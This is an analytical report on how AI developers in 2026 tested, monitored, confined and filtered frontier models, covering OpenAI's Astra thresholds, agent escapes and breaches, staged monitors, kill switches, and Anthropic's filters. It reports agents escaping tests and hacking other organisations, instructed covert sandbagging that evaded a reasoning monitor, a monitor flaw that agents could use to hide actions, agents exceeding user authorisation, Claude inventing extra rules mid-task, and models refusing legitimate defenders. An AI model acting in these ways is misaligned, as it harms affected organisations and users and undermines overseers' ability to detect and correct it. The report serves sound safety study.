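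The stronger evidence came from long attempts on real software. Experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and ordinary research tools, and supervised it without offering ideas. It broke into a browser after 29 hours, but that version turned out to lack some of the usual protections. OpenAI then asked it to attack the official release, which it broke into after another 12 hours. In a separate test, starting from an ordinary user account, it gained full control of a well-protected operating system in less than 12 hours.

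Tests by the outside security company Irregular had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the successful attacks used previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

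Whether Astra is Critical therefore depends on how many systems count as "many" and how much protection counts as "hardened". OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, though a sceptic could say that one browser and one operating system aren't many. The evidence supports OpenAI's choice, because an attacker needs only one good flaw in a widely used system.

The decision was also easier than the word "halt" suggests, because OpenAI already had safeguards it considered sufficient when it confirmed the level, so the designation didn't stop the release. If Critical had meant withholding Astra for a year, the company would have had a strong reason to interpret "many" and "hardened" more strictly. When a company judges whether its own model has crossed a threshold, a severe consequence for the company can make it less likely to decide that the model has.

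### Whether the rule triggers too often

A randomised laboratory trial with 153 novices gives some idea of whether the precautions of 2025 were necessary. The participants attempted a series of tasks modelled on the work needed to produce a virus. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

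The models seem to have given novices no useful help, but the trial was too small to establish that the alarm was false. Each group had about 76 people, and four succeeded with AI compared with five without it. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI runs from nine percentage points worse to six points better, so the trial can't rule out that AI nearly doubled the success rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling, the researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group.

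The trial is good evidence against the claim that a mid-2025 model could turn most beginners into competent virologists. It can't show whether such a model would help one determined person in a hundred, which is the kind of help that worries biosecurity experts. It also can't show what an expert could do with the same model, or what a novice could do with a much better one such as Astra. OpenAI accepts that more laboratory studies may overturn its High rating in biology.

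A false alarm at High does fairly little harm, because people can still use the model for most purposes. It mainly hurts researchers whose legitimate questions get refused, so the precaution is reasonable even if the chance of real danger is modest. A false alarm at Critical would do much more harm if it stopped development, so a company should demand better evidence before stopping.

High may soon stop distinguishing between models. OpenAI may retire two of the three biology tests on which Astra exceeded the threshold, because models now do so well on them that the tests can't show further progress. If every new model exceeds the thresholds, the tests only confirm what everyone already assumes. A company would then need slow, expensive laboratory trials to lift the precaution for a harmless model.

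### How tests miss a dangerous ability

Testers can also miss an ability that a model has. Getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation. To do this, OpenAI tries to test a version that rarely refuses, with the best tools available, and adjusts its methods to the access attackers would have. For example, if OpenAI planned to publish a model's files, testers should also try training the model further, as attackers could. OpenAI still treats the results as a lower bound on the model's ability, since users may find better methods after release.

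The length of a test can change its result. In the browser experiment, Astra succeeded after 29 hours, so a tester who stopped it after 24 would have recorded a failure. Longer tests are expensive, particularly when a model can use many helpers at once, and Astra could use up to 64. Outside testers often have less time than the developer. The UK's AI Security Institute could not complete its tests of how well overseers could monitor Astra when it worked as an agent.

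A model could also do badly on a test on purpose, which is called sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately failed. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate failures.

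A 16-point drop would have put Astra below the threshold on the questions about unpublished procedures, where its raw score was only 12 points above it. Astra sandbagged in these experiments because OpenAI told it to, so the results don't show that it would do so by itself. Still, OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch covert sandbagging if Astra tried it.

A developer can leave a model without a safeguard it needs simply by underestimating what the model can do. According to Jakub Pachocki's account in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had no monitor running on the model that broke into Hugging Face because the company had underestimated the model's abilities.

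### How far testing can fall behind

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, offer a mathematical model of late detection. They put all dangers on a single scale, y, and call an AI system's true level at time t yₜ. Testers report the highest level that any of their tests detects, ŷ. A function r(y) describes how sensitive the tests are at each level. The probability that the testers' estimate is no higher than some level x is then

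P(ŷ ≤ x) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from x to yₜ.

If sensitivity is a constant k, the chance that testers have noticed a system crossing a threshold y* is 1 − exp(−k(yₜ − y*)). The table shows this chance for three values of k.

| Distance past the threshold | k = 1 | k = 0.5 | k = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39% | 22% | 12% |
| 1 | 63% | 39% | 22% |
| 2 | 86% | 63% | 39% |
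| 4 | 98% | 86% | 63% |

On average, a system gets 1/k past the threshold before anyone notices, so halving the sensitivity k doubles the overshoot. Testers can compensate by setting the trigger below y*, the level that is really dangerous. To have a 95% chance of raising the alarm by the time a system reaches y*, they would have to set the trigger about 3/k below it, which is three units when k = 1 and six when k = 0.5. Weaker tests therefore need a wider margin, and any alarm set off by a system within that margin is a false one.

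Bova and colleagues give two reasons why the tests' sensitivity may be low. Testers don't know which abilities will appear next, so they may build tests for the wrong level. Competition between companies can also keep them from investing in tests or acting on the results. Bova and colleagues recommend building some tests close to the current frontier and others for much more severe dangers, so that a sudden jump in ability doesn't go unnoticed for long. OpenAI's biology tests show why both kinds are useful, since several tests for the High level are nearly too easy for models while those for the Critical level are still provisional.

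The model is theoretical, and nobody has measured k for real tests. Using a single scale is also a large simplification, because Astra is Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and below High in AI research. The model also assumes that tests never detect an ability that isn't there, which the inflated ExploitBench score contradicts. The model explains why testing tends to be late, but not how much lateness a company should accept to avoid false alarms.

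### Companies change their own thresholds

A company that sets its own thresholds can also change them, and some changes are improvements. Before testing Astra, OpenAI had begun replacing two of its tests for the Critical level in biology. In one of them, a variable name revealed how many correct answers each question had, and some versions of the model detected this. OpenAI published Astra's results on both the old and new tests. Astra was below the thresholds on both sets, so readers can see that the replacement didn't affect the verdict.

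Removing a whole category is harder for outsiders to check, because once a company stops testing for an ability, they lose the evidence that might have shown whether it was right to stop. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, arguing that it didn't fit the definition of severe harm and mostly needed solutions in society at large. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi agreed that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion but didn't think this excused OpenAI from tracking it.

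The same revision didn't yet specify how OpenAI would respond if a model reached Critical, the top level, as a critique called *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out. OpenAI said at the time that it expected to update the framework before any model got that far. It announced the next rewrite on 18 August 2026, 11 days after it had said that Astra might be Critical. Two weeks later, OpenAI published a document that set out the safeguards a Critical model needs and also announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient.

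The safeguards may well be good, but a company that defines the standard while a finished model is waiting for release is under pressure to choose one the model can meet. Writing the standard a year earlier would have avoided that pressure, although OpenAI would then have known less about what such a model could do.

OpenAI has since changed its procedures more than its levels. In November, it still used the label Critical, applying it to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security specialists, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a new requirement for a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. OpenAI now also uses safety cases and asks for stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. These checks catch some dangers that a capability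 threshold misses, because a model of modest ability can still fail a review if it behaves badly.

Anthropic's February 2026 policy dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Keeping the pledge could have put Anthropic at a disadvantage, but without it outsiders can't point to a test result that would oblige the company to stop.

The two companies' actions later in 2026 didn't closely match their written policies. Anthropic delayed its next major training run after dropping its pledge to pause, and OpenAI released Astra two days after confirming that it had reached the level marked "halt". Both decisions may have been right, but nobody could have predicted either from the thresholds alone.

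## Confinement, alerts and stop rules for AI agents

An AI agent can do harm before its developer has finished testing the model or decided whether to release it. Companies that run agents therefore have to judge individual actions as well as whole models. They choose how much an agent can access, what triggers an alert, and how long people may investigate before the work stops. In 2026, OpenAI tightened all three after its agents got into other organisations' systems.

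### What agents reached in 2026

In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face after escaping during a cybersecurity test. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials there, and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect customer data.

*'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the agents also breached a second company, and that Anthropic's Claude models hacked three companies during tests. Both developers had run their models without some of the usual safeguards. Testers may need to turn off refusals to measure a model's full ability, but they can still leave a monitor running. Monitoring is more important for an unrestrained model of unknown ability than for a finished product.

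On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training gained limited internet access and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI agents also hacked an Australian government website, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. California sued the company in November, and its attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. Neither the number of alleged incidents nor the number of organisations notified measures how much harm the agents did.

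The table compares the rules OpenAI published in August with those in force by November. The source for the later monitoring rules is The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

| | August 2026 | By November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Stronger isolation from the internet for risky work | No live internet access for frontier training |
| Monitoring | All reinforcement learning and tests with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol; all use of tools by Astra | All reinforcement learning and tests for models at least as capable as Astra; most work by models above GPT-5.5 Thinking; all internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent |
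| Stopping | Staff pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false | Once someone decides to stop a job, its output ends within 35 seconds |

### How much access an agent gets

During training, OpenAI now keeps frontier models in sandboxes, which restrict what a program can access, and cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Later, employees who use a model for practical work can give it access to the internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. At that stage, OpenAI relies more on monitoring and on the model's own good behaviour.

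This order makes sense because a developer knows least about a model's behaviour while it is still training. But an agent without internet access can't practise on live websites, which customers may want it to use. Engineers can build imitation sites, but that takes time and the imitations may be poor.

Confinement has a big advantage over monitoring because it works even when nobody recognises the bad behaviour. Banning internet access stops a theft that monitoring would have missed. But it also blocks every harmless download, and these blocks amount to many false alarms that nobody counts.

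Confinement can also fail, as it did in September, when the model was already supposed to be offline. Before resuming training on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. The test is useful, but a more capable model may find flaws the agents missed.

### What triggers an alert

In March, OpenAI's monitoring system still reviewed its staff's coding agent sessions only after they had ended (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). Such a review never interrupts harmless work, but it also can't stop an agent from causing harm during the session.

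The newer system checks agents while they work. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes the first three of its four stages, and Diario TI covers the fourth:

1. Small classifiers look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity.
2. An AI reviewer reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools.
3. An investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can read the agent's full history.
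4. In sensitive work, another automated check compares that history with network records before deciding whether to alert a person.

OpenAI tuned the first stage to catch as much as possible, even if it raises many false alarms. A false alarm there uses only a little computing power, whereas one that reaches the last stage takes up an employee's time and may stop a training run. It is therefore reasonable to require more evidence at each later stage.

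The classifiers may miss misbehaviour that nobody anticipated, so OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity they don't flag. If a model does something wrong once, the sample has a 5% chance of including it, but if the model does it 59 times, the chance of including at least one case rises to 95%. For frontier reinforcement learning and internal use of Codex, OpenAI skips the classifiers and sends everything to the reviewer.

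To test the system, OpenAI replayed the July incident. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI knew what had happened when it improved the monitors. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent check of the result.

In a pilot review, two outside safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also found weaknesses, including a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its safeguards in use, but the reviewers hadn't verified this. Even a monitor without such flaws works only if it can follow the model's reasoning, which is why OpenAI's leaders want monitorability to be a condition for further training.

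### How long people have before work stops

Under the August rules, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't show conclusively within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work.

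An agent could therefore keep working for about an hour after the monitors notice a problem. The delay after the act itself could be longer, because OpenAI is still working towards running checks at least every 30 minutes. An hour would have been short enough in July, when more than 30 hours passed between the escape and the breach, but it would be far too long if an agent were about to delete a database.

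In September, OpenAI's monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The run was expected to stop automatically but didn't, and staff were confused about whether it should have. They shut it down by hand around two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. Under the August rule, they should have paused it within half an hour of the alert.

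OpenAI then changed both how it decides to stop a run and how it stops one. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the company's guidelines of 29 September recommend an alert that can automatically pause the affected run as well as call a person. In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, the system behind the 35-second limit. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, every research job needs permission each time it asks a model for output, so staff can cut a job off without relying on the job's own code to stop it. If the system breaks down, no job can get model output. This is deliberately strict, because a technical fault could halt harmless research across the company.

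An automatic pause can be worthwhile even if nearly every alert is false. Suppose that pausing a run for an hour wastes $50,000 and that a breach would cost $10 million. By the cost rule, the company should pause whenever the chance of a breach exceeds about 0.5%. But if the monitors raised 20 such alerts a day, the run would be paused for 20 hours a day, and the company would need better monitors to get much training done.

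Nobody outside OpenAI knows which of these situations is closer to the truth. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the company hasn't said how often it uses Control Room to stop jobs or how many of those stops were false alarms. Without those numbers, outsiders can't tell whether this strict rule is too strict.

### The price of tightening late

OpenAI had to stop work twice to bring its training up to the new standards. In August, it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. In September, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, as saying staff couldn't proceed until their work met the requirements, however long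 that took. OpenAI says pausing put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

Tightening earlier would have slowed work too. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes 20% extra computing power. If a developer has a fixed number of chips and nearly all of them run monitored models, 70 days of work would take 84 days, a delay about as long as the two-week pause. If OpenAI had monitored everything for six months before July, it could have lost more time than it did in August.

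So delay alone doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong to wait. The better argument for acting earlier is that Hugging Face and other organisations bore part of the harm from the misses, so a developer that counts only its own delays will monitor too little. More monitoring would not have prevented the September pause, because the monitors had worked. OpenAI needed better confinement and a reliable way to stop the run.

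### Prompts that users approve by habit

A rule that stops a job after an alert can't restore a file the agent has already deleted. Coding agents on customers' computers have therefore often asked for permission before they act. This is less strict than it looks, because people stop reading the requests. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

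Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had an outside company run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, a permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. They rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Unnecessary requests seem to make later ones less useful.

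Anthropic's alternative, called auto mode, uses a classifier to approve or block actions. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers were barely paying attention and caught only six commands that it missed, so adding their review as a second layer would have raised the total only to 943.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a programmer whose files were at risk. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that work without interruptions. Still, neither problem is likely to fully explain such a large difference.

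Too many prompts also lead people to turn the safeguard off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips all permission checks. A company that asks about everything may therefore end up with less oversight than one that asks only about serious risks.

### How often automatic approvers are wrong

The classifier in auto mode works in two stages. A quick first stage errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first one flags. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the error rates:

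| | Harmless actions blocked | Real dangerous actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. Whether that is a good trade depends on how common dangerous actions are. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the second stage prevents about 780 false alarms for each extra miss. A false alarm usually does very little harm, because the agent looks for another way to do the task, while a miss could destroy months of work. On these numbers alone, the stricter first stage might seem better.

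But auto mode returns to manual approval after 20 blocks in a session. With a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, that would happen after about 235 harmless actions, and the user would be back to clicking through prompts. With a rate of 0.4%, it would take about 5,000. The laxer setting may therefore be safer in long sessions, because the classifier would screen more actions before manual approval returns.

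The 17% is uncertain because it comes from only 52 real cases in which Claude went beyond what the user had authorised. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a stress test in which auto mode missed 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones (about 20%). The researchers designed the tasks to be unclear, so these aren't the error rates to expect in ordinary work. But the results suggest that an automatic approver is least reliable when the user hasn't said exactly what the agent may do.

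Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It has also set a rule that auto mode should never approve sending code or secrets to outsiders. This absolute rule will block some legitimate transfers, but users can still make them by hand.

For less serious risks, a monitor can interrupt people only when something looks wrong. OpenAI built one for long sessions that pauses the agent if it seems to be getting around a restriction, and the user can let the agent continue if the alarm is false. People may also judge whole plans more carefully than single commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its individual requests, although many of those plan rejections may have nothing to do with safety.

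## Release decisions and filters on what users may ask

Once a developer can test a model and run it under control, it must decide who else may use it. It can keep the model to itself, share it with chosen partners, or sell it to the public, with filters on dangerous subjects. It can also relax the filters for users whose identity it has checked, or publish the model's weights so that anyone can download and run it.

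| Choice | Example | What honest users lose | What the developer can do if it was too lax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the model | GPT-6.1 Astra | The whole model | Outsiders have nothing to misuse |
| Share it with chosen partners | Claude Mythos Preview | The whole model, unless they are partners | Cut off a partner |
| Release it with filters | Claude Fable 5 | Help with the filtered subjects | Tighten the filters or withdraw the model |
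| Relax the filters for verified users | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Help with those subjects, if they can't get verified | Cut off a user |
| Publish the weights | GLM-5.2 | Nothing | Nothing that affects existing copies |

The best choice of safeguard depends partly on where the danger comes from. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. Filtering users' questions wouldn't have fixed that, because the model could have exceeded its scope while doing a harmless task for an honest user.

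The main worry about Claude Mythos Preview was what attackers would do with it. The model was so good at hacking that in April 2026 Anthropic gave it only to a small group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, through Project Glasswing. When the danger comes from a minority of users, a developer can reduce it by choosing who gets access or filtering their requests.

### Weights that nobody can recall

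A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for abuse, update the filters, cut off users and withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* points out that the developer loses all of these powers over downloaded copies. Anyone who downloads the model can also remove its safety training, as researchers did to Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing power. A test in which a published model refuses dangerous requests is therefore weak evidence that the versions other people make from it will refuse them too.

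Publishing weights also has large benefits. People can run a model privately, adapt it to neglected languages, audit it without the developer's permission and repeat each other's experiments. In 2024, a US government review concluded that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting open weights, but it recommended that the government prepare to act if models became more capable.

The MAIAM proposal would keep open weights for small models meant for learning, ask for registration as research models become more capable, and restrict frontier models to vetted organisations. Assessors would give each system four ratings, covering its abilities, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its purpose and safety record. The highest rating would decide the tier. Because one high rating is enough to raise the tier, errors accumulate across the four. If each rating wrongly put 5% of harmless systems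 in too high a tier, and the errors were independent, about 19% of them would be over-restricted. That may be acceptable for a decision nobody can reverse, but harder to justify for a hosted model that its developer can withdraw.

### From a score to a response

Filters let a developer sell a model to millions of people without giving all of them its most dangerous abilities. Anthropic's classifiers check both what the user asks and what the model produces. If a classifier's score passes the threshold, the system can respond in several ways.

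In Claude's apps, the system sends a flagged request to a weaker model and tells the user. When programmers connect their own software to Claude, the system by default blocks the request and returns a reason, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The programmer can choose to have a weaker model answer instead.

Under the cost rule, the threshold for switching a user to another model should be lower than the threshold for refusing, because a wrongful switch does less harm. Suppose a miss costs $100,000, a wrongful refusal costs $10, and a wrongful switch to a slightly worse model costs $1. The system should then refuse at about a 0.01% chance of harm but switch at about 0.001%. Switching only works if the second model is much less dangerous on that subject, since a determined attacker will use whatever help it gives.

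The mildest response is to answer the question and flag the conversation for later review. Since June, Claude has assessed many of its own conversations for this purpose. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that on Fable 5, Claude's flagging caught 78% of the potentially harmful conversations found by a more expensive classifier, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The first two figures don't count anything that both systems missed. A 1% rate would produce many false alarms across Claude's traffic, but each one has little effect on users because the system doesn't interrupt them.

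### What Fable 5 blocked at launch

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to the Glasswing partners. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with filters on cybersecurity, on biology and chemistry, on attempts to copy Claude's abilities into other models, and on work to build frontier AI. Flagged requests on the first three subjects went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

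The biology filter was exceptionally broad. Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but the company no longer thought that was enough. Tests suggested that Mythos 5 could help well-resourced teams develop new weapons, and such teams could disguise their work as ordinary research, such as making live vaccines, which requires growing the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company therefore launched the model "with almost all biology queries blocked".

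*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes a test with 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic set. Fable 5's filter blocked 43 of them, while Opus 4.8 answered them all.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
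| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection among giraffes. The test is small, and it shows the filter at only one moment. The difference between school biology and virology could be chance, but 15 blocks out of 15 can't be a rare mistake. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, a journalist's question the day after the launch, "What is protein?", also triggered a switch to the weaker model, although Fable 5 answered it normally soon afterwards.

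Anthropic said that its filters triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure counts both correct and mistaken triggers, so it is not the false-alarm rate, though some people have taken it that way. One of them, a security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US, found that the filters stopped legitimate security prompts much more often. Because the figure is an average over all users, it could also stay below 5% even if 4% of sessions were about biology and the filter interrupted every one of them.

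The broad filter was nevertheless better than withholding the model, which Anthropic says would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Programmers got Fable 5 earlier, and biologists could still use Opus 4.8, as they would have during the delay. That defence weakens over time, because a filter that is reasonable for a month can keep biologists from using Fable 5 for much longer if nobody narrows it.

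### Better classifiers and wider bans

Anthropic's older classifiers rarely blocked honest users. In early 2025, the company published results for its first "constitutional classifiers", which it trained using written rules about what to allow. The classifiers cut the success rate of a large set of artificial jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%.

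In January 2026, Anthropic reported on a newer system that refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. A check that takes little computing power screens every exchange, and a stronger classifier runs only on the suspicious ones. The system uses about a fortieth of the computing power needed to run a strong classifier on every exchange.

Fable 5's rate of nearly 5% is a hundred times the earlier figure, partly because it counts sessions rather than requests. A filter that wrongly stops 0.05% of requests will interrupt about 2.5% of sessions if each session has 50 requests. The rest of the difference could easily come from a change in what Anthropic wanted to stop, since even a very accurate classifier will block the giraffe question if it is instructed to block biology.

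In exchange, Anthropic got a filter that is hard to defeat. SC Media reports that the filter stopped every offensive hacking task in tests where nobody tried to evade it. In another test, an automated attacker had 400 turns to get help with a simple task and could go back and try again whenever the filter blocked it. The attacker succeeded in 5.4% of attempts against Fable 5, compared with 56.6% against Opus 4.8. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful help, and didn't find one. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test.

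### Limits that users couldn't see

Anthropic treated requests about building frontier AI models differently. It worried that Fable 5 would speed up rival developers who might not have adequate safeguards. According to the original system card, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic would make the model's help less effective on subjects such as AI chip design without telling users. It could do this by changing the user's prompt, altering the model's internal activity or adjusting a small part of the model.

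Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations used Claude as much as the average one, they would have got worse answers to roughly 30% of their requests.

A hidden false alarm also does more harm than a visible one. Someone who sees a refusal can rephrase the question or use another model. A researcher who doesn't know about the limit may spend weeks trying to fix code that the system has deliberately made worse, or publish a misleading measurement of what Claude can do. The researcher won't know to complain, so the company will find it harder to discover its mistake.

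AI researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert called the policy "appalling", and Will Brown of the start-up Prime Intellect told Wired it felt as though Anthropic trusted nobody else to do AI research, as Futurism reports. Anthropic conceded late on 10 June, the day after the launch, and said flagged requests would now visibly switch to Opus 4.8, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did.

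Anthropic had a real technical reason for hiding its filter at first, and Willison (2026) reproduces it in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*. People can probe a visible filter until they find a way around it, so making one robust enough takes time. A hidden filter can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms. Anthropic admitted that hiding the filter was "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

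That was the right decision, because even if the hidden filter made fewer mistakes, everyone doing related work had to wonder whether a bad answer was deliberate. The suspicion may have lasted. In November, users complained that Claude was obstructing long machine-learning projects, and an Anthropic executive denied that the company had trained it to sabotage work. He attributed some of the problems to "excess caution", in which Claude makes up extra rules during a long task and keeps following them after they stop being useful, according to Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic advises users to ask Claude to review its rules and drop the unnecessary ones.

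### Nineteen days without the model

The next dispute was about something the safeguards failed to block. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 didn't return until 1 July.

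Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the technique was minor. Less capable models, including the openly available Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration. If so, the suspension denied honest users access for almost three weeks and kept very little from attackers. But this is Anthropic's account of its own product, and officials had to decide before anyone had completed those comparisons.

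Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It raises more false alarms during routine coding, so users are still inconvenienced by a bypass that Anthropic believes gave attackers no special advantage.

A common scale for jailbreaks could help prevent such overreactions. Anthropic has drafted one with five levels, from zero to four. The level depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily someone could discover it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a zero, whatever its other scores.

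Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a notorious flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it then would have been serious, but today any scanner can find it. A lower score today is sensible for an old flaw that most organisations have fixed, but it could be misleading for new ones. Like marginal risk, the scale has a baseline that moves as freely available models improve, so jailbreaks that help attackers just as much will get lower scores.

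### How the false alarms fell

On 7 August, Anthropic announced a new biology classifier that reduced biology-related switches from Fable 5 to an Opus model by about 85% in its tests. Staff had rewritten the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts to comment on them, and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 should now answer users' questions about laboratory results, symptoms and schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to an Opus model.

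Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with a new cybersecurity filter on 1 September. The company's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that users of its coding agent can expect around 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of the reduction came from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for software flaws in source code, although it is still not allowed to write code to exploit them.

These figures don't separate improvements in the classifiers from laxer thresholds or changes in what Anthropic permits. Anthropic says its biology classifier got better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, which could serve good or bad purposes, and still generally catches harmful ones. But neither announcement gives the share of harmful requests the filter missed before and after the change, which outsiders would need to judge the tradeoff.

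The interruptions also cost Anthropic business. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions. Such commercial pressure is useful when a filter blocks harmless questions, such as those about giraffes, but dangerous if it leads a company to loosen a filter that works.

### When the model refuses a defender

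Cybersecurity is harder to filter than school biology because defenders and attackers often need the same information. In July, Anthropic explained how Fable 5's classifiers should treat four kinds of request:

| Kind of request | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware, sabotaging a water supply | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a client's systems to test them, writing exploits | Block until there are better checks on who is asking |
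| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, analysing logs, fixing known flaws | Allow, apart from occasional mistakes |

The second row covers the everyday work of professional testers. Anthropic accepts that only context separates their work from a crime, and a classifier usually can't check context.

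Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, measured how this problem affects people under attack. He and his colleagues at Scale, an AI data company, examined 2,390 real exchanges from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems from professional hackers. Any refusal was a false alarm because all the requests came from defenders.

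The models refused 12.2% of the requests, and some of the other answers were too vague to use. Refusals were most common in some of the most urgent work:

| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| Hardening a system against attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malicious software | 34.3% |
| Assessing weaknesses | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

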